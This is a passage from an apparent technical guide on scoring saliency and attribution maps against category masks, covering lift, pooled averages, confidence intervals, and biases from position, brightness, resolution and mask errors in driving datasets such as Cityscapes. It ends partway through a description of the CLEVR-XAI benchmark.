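An attribution share can't exceed 1, so lift can't exceed 1/*A<sub>c</sub>*. The limit is 2.5 for the road, 10 for the car and 50 for the traffic sign. To reach a lift of 2, the road would need 80 per cent of all the attribution, while the sign would need 4 per cent. Small categories can have extreme values in both directions, so they will tend to be at the top of a ranking by lift over many images, and often at the bottom too.

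The ceiling affects lift even when no category is near it. Suppose the pixels of a category are three times as bright as everything else in the image, so that its inside-outside ratio is 3. The two scores are related by

$$L_c = \frac{Q_c}{1 + A_c\,(Q_c - 1)}$$

The lift is 1.67 for a category the size of the road and 2.88 for one the size of the sign, even though the contrast with the surroundings is the same. Lift is measured relative to the image average, and a large category raises that average more.

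The inside-outside ratio has no such ceiling, but it compares each category with a different set of outside pixels. The sky's ratio in the table is slightly higher than the sign's, although their densities are identical, because excluding the sky takes more bright pixels out of the comparison than excluding the sign does. Density is simpler for comparing categories within one image because it has no reference group that changes from one category to the next.

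Lift is least informative when the category fills most of the picture. An object that covers 80 per cent of an image can't have a lift above 1.25. The *Score-CAM* paper notes that objects often fill most of the picture in ImageNet's validation photographs, making these photographs unsuitable for testing how well a map locates the object. In Kohlbrenner and colleagues' results, all the methods converged towards a perfect share once boxes covered more than half the image. Schulz and colleagues limited boxes to a third of the image in their test, so the maximum possible lift was always at least 3.

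Category size also limits the top-k share and IoU. With *k* at 100, the 20-pixel sign can fill at most 20 places, so its share can't exceed 0.2. IoU can't exceed the size of the smaller set of pixels divided by the size of the larger. For a salient set of 100 pixels, the maximum IoU is 1 for the car, but only 100/400 = 0.25 for the road and 20/100 = 0.2 for the sign. A salient set that lies entirely on the road therefore gets a lower IoU than one with only half its pixels on the car, which scores 50/150, or 0.33, so IoU is a poor choice for comparing categories of different sizes.

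Correcting for chance also doesn't make large and small categories equally easy for every method. Arras and colleagues recomputed their ranking score using only questions whose target object covered more than 1,000 pixels. Among correctly answered questions, the average rose from 0.53 to 0.65 for integrated gradients, but only from 0.72 to 0.73 for LRP. The chance level changed by the same amount for both methods, so it can't explain the difference between these gains, and a correction that depends only on area can't remove it.

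### Choosing a score

| What one wants to know | Score | Value for a uniform map | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the attribution is in this category? | Attribution share | *A<sub>c</sub>* | 0 to 1 |
| How much attribution does a typical pixel of this category have? | Attribution density | The image average | From 0, with no fixed maximum |
| How many times its uniform share does the category have? | Lift | 1 | 0 to 1/*A<sub>c</sub>* |
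| How much brighter is the category than everything else? | Inside-outside ratio | 1 | From 0, with no maximum |
| How much of the possible excess over a uniform map does the category have? | Chance-corrected share | 0 | −*A<sub>c</sub>*/(1 − *A<sub>c</sub>*) to 1 |

The uncorrected share is the right score when the total matters. If an engineer wants to know how much of a steering network's attribution lies outside the road, the answer in the street scene is 60 per cent, regardless of the fact that 60 per cent of the image is also outside the road. Lift doesn't measure this total, since a traffic sign with a lift of 10 could still account for only a fifth of the attribution. With a complete method and signed scores, the uncorrected share is also the only one of these numbers that is a fraction of the output.

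The uncorrected share is a sensible score for grading a method when the evidence lies in one known object. If the network can answer a question only by using a small sphere, a perfect map has a share of 1 whatever the sphere's size. Lift, which divides the share by the fraction of the picture the object covers, would give the same map 100 for a sphere covering one per cent of the picture and 20 for a sphere covering five per cent.

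Category size matters less when two models or two attribution methods are compared on the same image with the same masks. Both shares are divided by the same area share, so the correction changes neither their order nor their ratio. If the road covers 0.40 of the image and its saliency share is 0.40 under one model and 0.50 under another, its lift is 1.00 and 1.25. The second model's figure is 25 per cent higher with or without the correction.

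That simple relationship may not hold when we average over images. Kohlbrenner and colleagues compared guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, with a version of LRP that uses different rules in different layers. They tested both methods on the same 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with the same boxes. Guided backpropagation had the higher average share, 0.710 against 0.690, but the lower average lift, 1.64 against 1.70. Averaging the lifts gives more weight to photographs with small objects, where LRP did better. For objects that filled no more than a quarter of the picture, LRP's average share was 0.347, compared with 0.312 for guided backpropagation.

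### Averaging over images

Suppose a driving dataset has only two images. In one, a city street between tall buildings, the sky covers 1 per cent of the image and has 4 per cent of the attribution. In the other, an open motorway, the sky covers 30 per cent and has 15 per cent of the attribution.

| | Area share of sky | Attribution share of sky | Lift | Chance-corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
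| City street | 0.010 | 0.040 | 4.00 | 0.03 |
| Motorway | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.50 | −0.21 |
| Mean | 0.155 | 0.095 | 2.25 | −0.09 |

The mean of the two lifts is 2.25, which suggests that the network attends to the sky more than its size would predict. But we can also add up the attribution shares, add up the area shares, and divide one sum by the other:

$$L_c^{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_i S_c^{(i)}}{\sum_i A_c^{(i)}} = \frac{0.04 + 0.15}{0.01 + 0.30} = 0.61$$

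This pooled lift leads to the opposite conclusion. Both calculations are correct. The mean lift gives each image the same weight, while the pooled lift weights each image by the amount of sky in it, so the motorway image counts thirty times as much as the city street image.

The mean lift describes the average image that contains some sky. The pooled lift describes sky pixels across the dataset, most of which are on the motorway. In most studies the pooled lift is the safer summary, because lifts from tiny masks are unstable. If a few stray pixels add 0.03 to the sky's attribution share, the lift rises by 3 in the city street and by only 0.1 on the motorway. Without them, the city's lift might have been 1. The average chance-corrected share doesn't divide by a small area, so it agrees with the pooled lift and is negative here.

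The two averages also differ widely in real data. On PASCAL VOC, one version of LRP in Kohlbrenner and colleagues' table has a mean lift of 2.66. Its average share is 0.539, and the uniform map's average share, which equals the average area of the boxes, is 0.322, so its pooled lift is only 0.539 / 0.322 = 1.67. A reader who took the mean lift to mean that the objects receive 2.66 times their fair share of the attribution would greatly overestimate the total on the objects.

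Neither average shows that the sky's lift is high in one image and low in the other. Kohlbrenner and colleagues deal with this by plotting the average share against box size, with the uniform map as a baseline. A similar plot for a driving dataset would have one point per image, with the sky's area share on the horizontal axis and its attribution share on the vertical axis. Points above the diagonal have a lift above 1. If those points are all on the left, the high mean lift comes from images with very little sky.

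Averaging inside-outside ratios can also give contradictory results. If the ratio is 4 in one image and 0.25 in another, the mean is 2.125, so the category seems about twice as bright as its surroundings. But the outside-inside ratios of Bach and colleagues would be 0.25 and 4, which also average 2.125, so the surroundings seem about twice as bright as the category. Taking the reciprocal of a published average of outside-inside ratios therefore doesn't give the average of the inside-outside ratios. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios removes the contradiction and gives a typical ratio of 1 in both directions, but it fails if any ratio is zero or infinite.

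### Categories that are missing from some images

If an image contains no traffic sign, the sign's attribution share and area share are both zero, so its lift is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The mean lift can therefore include only images that have a sign. There is no need to exclude the other images from the pooled lift, because they add nothing to either sum.

Hinns and Martens use segment attribution tables, which list the attribution density of each named segment in a picture. For signed maps, they average the scores in the segment and then take the absolute value. Their **relative aggregation** averages a segment's density over only the pictures in which it appears, while their **absolute aggregation** averages over all the pictures and counts the density as zero where the segment is missing.

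They also rank the segments in each picture by density, with 1 as the highest, and average the ranks. Under absolute aggregation, a missing segment gets a rank one below the last segment present. An invented example shows how much the choice of aggregation matters. Four pictures each contain a car with a density of 2 and a road with a density of 1, and one also contains a traffic sign with a density of 3.

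| Segment | Relative mean density | Absolute mean density | Relative mean rank | Absolute mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Road | 1 | 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Traffic sign | 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 2.5 |

The sign ranks first under relative aggregation and last under absolute aggregation. Relative aggregation measures how strongly the map responds to a sign when one is present, which is what someone looking for a rare shortcut needs to know. Absolute aggregation also depends on how common signs are. Hinns and Martens point out that absolute aggregation is likely to rank segments higher when they appear in more pictures and can hide rare cases, so they print the relative rank and the number of pictures beside each segment's name.

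The penalty for being absent also depends on how many other segments are found. With twelve possible segments, a missing one gets rank 5 in a picture where the segmentation network found four, and rank 12 where it found eleven. The network also misses some segments that are present, so a segment that is hard to detect can rank low even if the classifier relies on it.

Averaging ranks keeps a picture with unusually high scores from dominating the result, but it discards how much the segments differ in density. A car ranks one place above the road whether its density is ten times the road's or 1.01 times.

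### Putting maps on the same scale

Multiplying a whole map by a constant changes its densities but not its attribution shares, lifts or inside-outside ratios. Densities are therefore comparable between images only if the maps share a scale. Hinns and Martens make the related point that a *Global Saliency* score of 15 for a segment means little until it is compared with the score for another segment or another model.

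Even a complete method can give different images different total attributions. If the scores add up to the model's output, an image with an output of 0.9 has three times as much attribution to distribute as one with an output of 0.3. For a steering network, the total is small when the car drives straight, so average signed densities over a whole drive mostly reflect the bends. Densities also depend on image resolution, because doubling an image's height and width spreads the same total over four times as many pixels. The densities then fall to about a quarter, while the lifts stay roughly the same.

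The scale also affects pooling. To get the pooled lift of 0.61, we first divided each map by its own total. If we pool the raw scores instead, the sky's pooled lift is 0.90 when the motorway map's total is ten times the city map's, and 0.32 when the city map's total is ten times the motorway map's. Pooling raw scores makes sense only if the totals are meaningful, as the steering angle might be, and even then a single extreme map can determine the result.

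Pfau and colleagues compared skin-lesion classifiers trained on different selections of the same photographs. They reasoned that complete maps from two models should be on the same scale if the models are equally confident. But two of their models had clearly different distributions of attribution (*P* < 0.0001), although they found no difference in confidence (*P* = 0.67). They concluded that each model's maps need to be normalised separately even when confidence levels are comparable. Their test doesn't prove that the models were equally confident, but normalising takes little effort and guards against differences in scale either way.

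Their main figure shows densities as z-scores. For each dataset, they subtract the mean of all pixels in all images from the density, then divide by the standard deviation of those pixels. A z-score of zero means that the category is as bright as the average pixel, which corresponds to a lift of 1. The standard deviation is very sensitive to extreme values, so a model with a few very bright pixels will have z-scores closer to zero. They also propose a top-k share, which doesn't depend on the scale of the saliency values, with *k* set as a percentage of the image's pixels.

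Besides density, Böhle and colleagues computed a "gain", which divides the relevance in a brain region by the average relevance in the same region among healthy people. They had aligned all the scans to one standard brain, so a region has the same number of voxels in everyone and its size cancels. The gain corrects for size without using an area share, and it also corrects for anything else that raises a region's relevance in both patients and healthy people.

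The gain becomes huge when the reference value is close to zero. Böhle and colleagues varied a setting of LRP that controls how strongly negative contributions count, and compared the ten highest regions each time. The lists agreed best for summed relevance and a little less for density, but were relatively unstable for the gain. The researchers suspect that very low relevance in healthy people inflated some of the gains. The stability of the sums is only weak evidence in their favour, because they largely follow region size, which the setting doesn't change.

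### How certain is the result?

Neighbouring pixels in a saliency map have similar scores, so they aren't independent observations. If Grad-CAM stretches an 8 by 8 grid over 128 by 128 pixels, the map has 16,384 pixels but only 64 computed values. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so treating the pixels as independent makes it at least 16 times too small. More importantly, the pixels of one image can't be used to estimate how much the result would change with other images.

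The bootstrap is a simple way to estimate that variation. For a dataset of 500 unrelated photographs, each bootstrap sample contains 500 photographs drawn at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The middle 95 per cent of the scores from a few thousand such samples is an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval. For the pooled lift, each draw has to keep an image's attribution share and area share together.

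Frames from a driving video are not unrelated photographs. Two frames a tenth of a second apart show almost the same road, so the unit to resample is the whole drive, with all its frames. Suppose a dataset has 20 drives of 500 frames each, and 30 per cent of the variation in the sky's share is between drives. The standard formula for the effective number of independent frames gives

$$\frac{10{,}000}{1 + (500 - 1) \times 0.3} \approx 66$$

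A bootstrap over individual frames would treat the 10,000 frames as independent and give a confidence interval about twelve times too narrow. Recording more drives would make the estimate more precise, but recording more frames on the same drives would barely help. With only four or five drives, even a bootstrap over drives is unreliable, so it is better to show the result for each drive separately.

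Medical researchers have the same problem with repeated scans. Böhle and colleagues had 969 brain scans from 344 people, with up to three scans each, and they split the data into training and test sets by person instead of by scan. A confidence interval for their relevance scores should likewise be computed by resampling people. The problem is milder in Kohlbrenner and colleagues' PASCAL VOC results. They took one measurement for each object class in a photograph, which gave about 15,000 measurements from about 10,000 photographs, so any resampling should keep measurements from the same photograph together.

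To compare two models, one should compute both scores on each resampled set of drives and take the difference. Some drives have a lot of sky for both models, and this shared variation cancels in the difference. The resulting interval applies only to those two trained networks. Testing whether the same architecture would give a similar result if retrained from different random starting weights requires several training runs.

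Testing more categories makes a false positive more likely. If none of twelve categories differs between two models, and we test each at the 5 per cent level, the probability of at least one false positive is 46 per cent when the tests are independent. Comparing the categories with one another raises the risk further, because there are 66 pairs to test.

Hinns and Martens compare each pair of segments with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one tends to score higher than the other in the same picture, and apply Holm's correction to the results. Holm's method compares the smallest of the *m* p-values with 0.05/*m*, the next smallest with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. Suppose four tests give 0.001 for the car, 0.015 for the sky, 0.02 for the road and 0.20 for the sign. The thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so every result except the sign's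 passes. With 66 pairs, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.00076.

The test needs a value for both segments in every picture, so it uses absolute aggregation. A significant difference between two segments may then reflect how often each one appears instead of how bright it is. Testing only the pictures that contain both segments would avoid this but make the sample smaller.

Holm's correction remains valid when the tests depend on one another, as they do here because the shares add up to one. If a second network gives the car in the street scene 400 units of attribution instead of 200 and leaves every other pixel unchanged, the total rises to 1,200. The road's share then falls from 0.40 to 0.33 and its lift from 1 to 0.83. With enough drives, this fall would be statistically significant even though the road's scores did not change. The ratio of the road's density to the buildings' is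 1.33 in both networks, so comparing pairs of categories can show that the change came from the car.

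## Why are road and sky hard to compare even after correcting for size?

Comparing the densities of two categories within one map assumes that the attribution method treats both kinds of pixel alike, which is rarely true for road and sky. The sky is bright, smooth and at the top of the picture, while the road is darker, crossed by painted lines and at the bottom. Each of these differences can change an attribution map even if the network relies equally on both categories, and dividing by area doesn't correct for any of them.

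### Pixel frequencies

Category sizes vary a lot between datasets. The table gives the percentage of pixels in each category for two driving datasets, Cityscapes and *InfraParis* (2023). The Cityscapes figures are approximate and come from a count in *Adding Seemingly Uninformative Labels Helps in Low Data Regimes* (2020).

| Category | Cityscapes | InfraParis |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 37 | 9.8 |
| Building | 20 | 12.7 |
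| Vegetation | 14 | 13.0 |
| Car | 7 | 3.4 |
| Sky | 3 | 10.1 |
| Pole | 1 | 0.8 |
| Traffic sign | 0.6 | 0.2 |

*VOLA* gives a lower figure for road in Cityscapes, 32.6 per cent, perhaps because the two counts use different images or treat unlabelled pixels differently. Its figure for road in nuImages, a third driving dataset, is 21.2 per cent.

Road covers about twelve times as much of the picture as sky in Cityscapes, but slightly less than sky in InfraParis. As a result, the road's pooled lift can't exceed about 2.7 in Cityscapes but could reach 10 in InfraParis.

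Much of the variation in road and sky area comes from the camera and the streets. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) compares Cityscapes with two older datasets, CamVid and KITTI. CamVid has far more sky because its cameras have a tall field of view. KITTI has less flat ground and more vegetation because its cars drove through quieter suburbs. About 14 per cent of Cityscapes images contain no sky at all.

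Cropping also changes the share of the picture that each category covers. Bojarski and colleagues feed PilotNet only a rectangle cut from the camera picture. Suppose a picture is 37 per cent road and 3 per cent sky, and we cut off the top quarter, which contains two thirds of the sky and no road. The road then covers 37/75 of what remains, or 49 per cent, and the sky covers 1/75, or 1.3 per cent. The road is now 37 times as large as the sky, up from about 12 times.

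The area share must therefore be calculated from the cropped masks. If the sky covers 1.3 per cent of the cropped picture and holds 1.3 per cent of the attribution, its lift is 1. Dividing by the published 3 per cent instead would give 0.44, and the sky would seem to receive less attribution than expected for its size.

### Position

In pictures from a camera fixed to a car, a pixel's position alone is a good clue to its category. Cordts and colleagues found the most common label at each pixel location in their training images and used the resulting map as the prediction for every test image. This constant map had an IoU of 80 per cent for road. Two regions of equal size with that IoU share about 89 per cent of their pixels. The IoU was 22 per cent for sky, whose outline depends on the buildings and trees, and zero for poles and traffic signs.

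The road is at the bottom centre of nearly every picture, so an attribution map with a fixed bright patch there would give the road a high lift even if the patch had nothing to do with the picture's content.

Such a patch can come from the network's structure. PilotNet's first convolutional layer moves a 5 by 5 filter across the image in steps of two pixels. Without padding, the filter covers a corner pixel once and a pixel well inside the image four to nine times, so pixels in the middle have more routes to the output, all else being equal. The network can also learn to weight some positions more heavily, because the fully connected layers after the convolutions have separate weights for each location.

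Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, measured a bias of this kind in VideoMamba, a video classifier that processes a clip's patches in sequence. One of its two passes runs backwards through the clip and ends, just after processing the first frame, at the position used for classification. The first frame had the highest score under Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, in 86.7 per cent of 300 clips from Kinetics-400, a dataset of human action videos. Each clip had 16 frames, so chance would give about 6 per cent.

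They then gave the network pure noise, which contains no evidence in any frame. In one of their tests, MambaLRP, a version of LRP for this type of network, still gave earlier frames higher scores, with a correlation of −0.72 between a frame's score and its number. The same test can check for bias by position within a picture instead of over time. If a steering network's maps for noise images are brighter at the bottom than at the top, the road has an advantage over the sky that comes only from being lower in the picture.

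They also tested a map that always peaks at the centre of the frame. In clips of people handling objects, its highest point fell inside a box around a hand or object in 70 per cent of frames. Integrated gradients also scored 70 per cent, and Layer-CAM scored 66 per cent. The centre map contains no information about the network, so these scores are weak evidence that the other two methods found what the network used. But when the researchers masked and restored parts of the frames in order of saliency, integrated gradients did about twice as well as the centre map.

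### Texture

A network's early filters mostly respond to contrast. For example, a filter that subtracts the pixels on its left from those on its right computes a difference of zero on a patch of clear sky. If the filter's bias is slightly negative, the ReLU unit after it is off and passes no gradient, so the patch gets no attribution through that filter.

Low saliency density in the middle of the sky is only weak evidence that the network ignores the sky. The network might, for example, use a smooth, bright area above the road as a sign of an open motorway. A gradient map would show much of this influence along the skyline, where the filters are active, and the skyline belongs as much to the buildings as to the sky. Plain asphalt has the same problem, but the Cityscapes road class also includes painted markings, which have strong edges.

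Edges also favour thin objects. Suppose a map gives the same score to every pixel that lies inside an object and within two pixels of its outline, and zero to all the others. Every pixel of a pole four pixels wide gets that score, but only 7.8 per cent of the pixels do in a car that fills a square of 100 by 100 pixels. The pole's density is therefore about 13 times the car's, even though the map uses no information about driving.

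### Brightness

Gradient times input gives bright pixels larger scores than dark ones with the same derivative. Integrated gradients multiplies a pixel's average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so which category scores higher depends on the choice of baseline.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, sky pixels are at 0.9 and asphalt pixels at 0.3. The average gradient along the path is 0.1 for both. The scores, as absolute values, are:

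| Baseline | Sky pixel | Asphalt pixel | Sky divided by asphalt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.09 | 0.03 | 3 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0.04 | 0.02 | 2 |
| White (1) | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The network is equally sensitive to a sky pixel and an asphalt pixel, but the sky pixel gets three times as much attribution as the asphalt pixel with a black baseline and one seventh as much with a white one. Correcting for area doesn't change these ratios, because the scores are already per pixel.

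Occlusion has a similar problem because a mid-grey patch changes the sky by 0.4 but the asphalt by only 0.2. Colour encoding also matters. PilotNet receives one brightness plane and two colour planes. Grey asphalt has a neutral colour, so with gradient times input, its colour planes contribute nothing if the software stores neutral as zero, but may contribute a lot if it stores neutral as 128.

A plain gradient avoids the multiplication but does not satisfy completeness. Someone who needs a complete method can run integrated gradients twice, once with a black baseline and once with a white one. If the sky's density is higher than the road's both times, the choice between those two baselines doesn't explain the result.

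### Resolution

If each Grad-CAM cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, a traffic sign of 10 by 10 pixels inside one cell fills 100 of its 1,024 pixels and receives about 9.8 per cent of its attribution. The rest goes to whatever surrounds the sign, such as a wall or the sky, even if the network used only the sign. Every pixel in the cell has the same score, so the sign and its surroundings also have the same density in that cell.

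Road and sky lose much less, because most of their pixels lie in cells that they fill completely. Cordts and colleagues measured how much detail is lost on a coarse grid. They shrank the correct labels, keeping the most common label in each block, and then enlarged the result to full size. The table shows the IoU between the enlarged labels and the originals, in per cent.

| Block width in pixels | Road | Sky | Car | Traffic sign | Pole |
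|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.6 | 94.5 | 96.2 | 84.2 | 69.5 |
| 32 | 96.0 | 88.7 | 88.0 | 56.8 | 30.9 |
| 128 | 86.2 | 69.9 | 67.3 | 17.9 | 5.7 |

These block widths are in pixels of the full camera picture. If a network first shrinks the picture by a factor of four, a cell that covers 32 pixels of the network's input covers 128 pixels of the original. At that scale, even perfect labels for poles nearly vanish.

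Newer models can still have this problem. *VOLA* uses a vision-language model that represents a picture as tokens, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. It adds a separate decoder because stretching the tokens directly to full size would have blurred thin structures and boundaries. An attribution map with one score per token has the same blur.

We can estimate how much of a map spills outside each category's mask before looking at any attribution. For each category, we draw a map that is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, average it over the grid cells, stretch it back to full size and compute the share that stays inside the mask. If only a tenth of a perfectly placed map stays inside the traffic signs, we can learn little about the network from a low share for signs.

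A finer map doesn't always solve the problem. PilotNet's maps have nearly pixel-level detail, but the sliding test still needed its 30-pixel margin because units in the higher layers respond to larger areas. Adding that margin to each side of a 10 by 10 pixel sign produces a 70 by 70 pixel square, and the sign fills only 2 per cent of it.

### Errors in the masks

Annotators don't always agree on hand-drawn masks. Two annotators for Cityscapes independently labelled the same 30 images and gave the same label to 96 per cent of the pixels. Leaving out pixels that either had marked as unclear raised the agreement to 98 per cent. This level of agreement is very good for the road, but the 4 per cent in dispute is more than sky's share of the whole dataset. If most of the disagreement lies along boundaries, as seems likely, it affects poles and signs far more than the road.

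Some apparent errors follow from how Cityscapes defines its classes. It counts holes as part of the surrounding object, so a driver visible through a windscreen belongs to the car. By the same rule, small gaps of sky between branches would belong to the tree. The dark twigs and bright gaps produce many strong edges, so a gradient map could give vegetation a high density there because of the sky behind it. Cityscapes also puts the back of a traffic sign in a leftover class called "static", along with street lights and distant mountains.

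The road label is broad in a different way. *VOLA* points out that it merges the car's own lane with bicycle and oncoming lanes, which mean different things to a driver. A high share of saliency on the road could come entirely from any one of these lanes.

Quick annotation leaves out the pixels that many saliency maps highlight most. Cityscapes also has 20,000 images that annotators labelled in under seven minutes each, compared with more than an hour and a half for a detailed one. The quick labels agree with the detailed labels on 97 per cent of the pixels they cover, but they cover only 67.5 per cent of the picture. They leave out small or distant objects and areas near object boundaries, so an edge-sensitive map could have half its attribution in the unlabelled third.

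Predicted masks have the same weakness in thin objects. The best segmentation network that Cordts and colleagues trained in 2016 had an IoU of 97 per cent for road and 94 per cent for sky, but only 65 per cent for traffic signs and 47 per cent for poles. Later networks are better, but the error for each class still matters more than the average error. A network trained on 500 Cityscapes images also scored 3.8 points higher on pictures from the end of the year, which Cordts and colleagues attribute to softer light. If masks improve under cloud, a difference in attribution between sunny and cloudy drives could come from the segmentation network instead of the driving network.

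Padding the masks, as Hinns and Martens do, affects thin objects most. Adding two pixels on each side increases the area of a 100 by 100 pixel car by 8 per cent, but it doubles the width of a four-pixel-wide pole, so half of the pole's padded mask is background.

Recomputing the shares with every mask two pixels narrower and two pixels wider shows how much of each category's attribution lies near its edges. If the sky holds 12 per cent of the attribution and 9 of those 12 points lie within two pixels of the skyline, narrowing the mask reduces the sky's share to 3 per cent, which means that most of its attribution was at the edge.

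### Null maps

A null map carries no information about how the model uses the image in question. Scoring it with the same masks shows what each category would receive anyway. If *B<sub>c</sub>* is the null map's share for category *c*, we can divide the observed share by it:

$$\text{ratio to the null map} = \frac{S_c}{B_c}$$

Lift is the special case in which the null map is uniform. Other null maps also contain some of the biases described above.

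Eye-tracking research provides a precedent. People tend to look near the centre of a photograph, so a model that predicts a blob in the centre of every picture can score well regardless of what the pictures show. Researchers therefore use a shuffled version of the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the predicted map is higher at a place where people looked in that picture than at a place where people looked in other pictures. The central blob scores about 0.5 on this measure, the same as guessing, because both sets of places cluster in the centre.

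For attribution maps, the equivalent is to score the masks of one image with the maps of other images. Let *ã<sub>p</sub><sup>(j)</sup>* be the score of pixel *p* in the map of image *j*, after dividing by the map's total. With *I* images, the average share that the swapped maps give to category *c* in image *i* is

$$B_c^{(i)} = \frac{1}{I-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\;\sum_{p \in M_c^{(i)}} \tilde{a}_p^{(j)}$$

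This is also the share we would get by averaging the other images' maps into a **mean map** and scoring that once. Using the mean map is quicker, but scoring the **swapped maps** separately also shows how much the share varies. If the sky's observed share is higher than its share under 195 of 200 swapped maps, ordinary variation between maps is an unlikely explanation. The two methods can give different results for scores such as IoU and the pointing game, so the swapped maps are better for those. For either method, the other images should come from other drives, because neighbouring video frames have nearly the same map.

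**Shifted maps** are made by sliding the image's own saliency map sideways, so that the part that leaves one side re-enters on the other. This preserves the map's peaks and the total in each row, but separates the peaks from the objects they fell on. Shifted maps are a good null for cars, signs and poles but a poor one for road and sky, because a bright patch on a wide road usually lands on road again after the shift.

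An **edge detector** scores each pixel by how sharply the brightness changes around it. Its map depends on the picture but not on the network, so comparing it with the attribution helps show whether texture explains the result. If the sky has 1 per cent of both the edge map and the attribution, its low attribution may reflect only its lack of edges. A brightness map provides the same kind of check for methods that multiply by the input. It scores each pixel by its distance from the baseline value, which is what integrated gradients would produce if the average gradient were equal everywhere.

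An **untrained network** has the model's architecture but random weights. Running the same attribution method on it reproduces the coarse grid, the uneven filter coverage and the multiplication by pixel values. (Researchers also use untrained networks to test explanation methods.) The result depends on the random weights, so one should average over several sets. Random filters are probably less selective for edges than trained ones, so using them may underestimate the effect of texture.

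The street scene from the earlier sections shows how much the choice matters. The road has 0.40 of the attribution and the sky 0.12. Suppose the mean map gives 0.55 to this scene's road pixels and 0.02 to its sky pixels. For a brightness map with a black baseline, suppose sky pixels have a value of 0.9, road pixels 0.3 and all others 0.45.

| Null map | Null share of road | Null share of sky | Ratio for road | Ratio for sky |
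|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (lift) | 0.40 | 0.08 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean map | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 6.0 |
| Brightness map | 0.28 | 0.17 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The sky scores somewhat higher than the road by lift. It scores much higher when compared with the mean map, because its part of the picture gets very little attribution in other images. When compared with the brightness map, the road scores higher, and the sky gets less attribution than its brightness alone would predict.

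All three ratios are correct, but their relevance depends on the attribution method. The brightness map is irrelevant for plain gradients, but it is a serious alternative explanation for integrated gradients with a black baseline. The ratio of 6.0 is also sensitive to small changes in its denominator. If the mean map gave the sky 0.03 instead of 0.02, the ratio would fall to 4. Like lift, the ratio to the mean map has a ceiling, which is 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for the road and 50 for the sky.

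### Does a position baseline remove real reliance?

It makes sense for a driving network to rely on the bottom centre of the picture, because the road is there. The mean saliency map reflects both this reliance and any bias in the saliency method, so dividing by the mean map removes both.

If the road mask were the same in every image, a saliency map swapped in from another image would give the road the same share as it did in its own image. Averaged over the dataset, the null share would equal the observed share, so the pooled ratio would be 1 whether the road held 5 or 95 per cent of the attribution. Real road masks are fairly close to this, as the constant label map's IoU of 80 per cent shows. A pooled ratio near 1 for the road is therefore almost guaranteed and is not evidence that the network neglects the road.

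The position baseline tests only whether the attribution follows a category as it moves from picture to picture. This is useful for cars, signs and the sky, but almost useless for the road. The objection is right about the road, which is a good reason to print the uncorrected share beside the ratio. It doesn't justify relying on lift, though, because a high lift for the road could still come from a fixed patch that doesn't depend on the picture.

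Trędowicz and colleagues make a partial correction for position. They calculate how much could reach the classifier from each position regardless of content, then divide each frame's score by the square root of that amount. In the street scene, the mean map's lift is 1.375 for the road and 0.25 for the sky. Dividing each category's lift by the square root of the mean map's lift gives 0.85 for the road and 3.0 for the sky. Both values fall between the original lift and the result of dividing by the mean map's full lift. The square root has no special justification. An earlier version of their method worked best with a different exponent on each dataset, and they chose a single value for all three partly to avoid tuning it to each benchmark.

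Their results also suggest that a map with a positional bias can still be informative. MambaLRP favours the first frame, but on one of their three datasets it was better than their own method at identifying the frames the classifier needed.

Two null maps, one from an untrained network and one from the trained network given noise, can help separate learned reliance from the method's own bias. Dividing by the first leaves learned preferences in place, because an untrained network has learned nothing about roads. The second can reflect both learned preferences and those built into the network's structure. If noise produces a map that is bright at the bottom in the trained network but not in untrained ones, the preference probably came from training.

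We can also compare categories at the same location. A patch near the top may show sky in some images, a building in others and a tree in the rest. If its average attribution is higher when it shows sky, position can't be the reason, although texture and brightness still could be. Hinns and Martens record each segment's position in their tables, so readers can group their results by location.

Road and sky rarely occupy the same part of the image when the camera is fixed to a car, so they have to be compared through other categories, with sky compared to buildings near the top, buildings to cars in the middle, and cars to road lower down. Each step adds error. Shifting the image content vertically allows a more direct comparison, but a network trained with one camera position may behave strangely if the road appears at the top. Sideways shifts are safer for PilotNet because its training data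 include simulated views from a car that is off-centre or pointing the wrong way. These shifts can show whether the attribution follows the road to the left or right, but they don't put road and sky in the same place.

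## Which explanation methods put attribution where the answer is known to lie?

Null maps provide a baseline, but to grade an attribution method we also need images where we know which regions the network used, and we rarely know this for ordinary photographs. Arras and colleagues cite earlier findings that image classifiers can miss a cow on a beach and report a herd of sheep in a green, hilly landscape that has none. If a network recognises cows partly by the grass, a faithful map puts some attribution on the grass. A test that accepts only attribution on the cow would count this as an error.

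The remedy is to build images in which the answer can come from only one place. The background has to be uninformative. Each image should also contain several objects, only one of which matters, because otherwise a method could pass the test by highlighting every object.

### Questions about rendered objects

Arras and colleagues built the CLEVR-XAI benchmark from questions about rendered objects. For each picture and question, the network chooses one of 28 answers. The 10,000 pictures show objects in random positions, often partly hiding one another. The 39,761 simple questions each ask for the colour, shape, size or material of one object. Each picture has about four of these questions, which can ask about different objects, so the correct map can change while the picture stays the same, whereas an edge detector would give the same map for every question about a picture.

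Each simple question has a single-object mask, which covers only the object the question is about, and an all-objects mask, which covers every object in the picture. The single-object mask covers an average of 428 of the 16,384 pixels, so an average of 0.026 of a uniform map's attribution falls inside it. All the objects together fill 16 per cent of the picture.

The network answered 98.2 per cent of the simple questions correctly. Neither mask includes shadows, so the network could in principle identify an object's shape, but not its colour, from its shadow. On colour questions, the shares for the best methods were almost the same as on all questions (0.87 compared with 0.85 for LRP).

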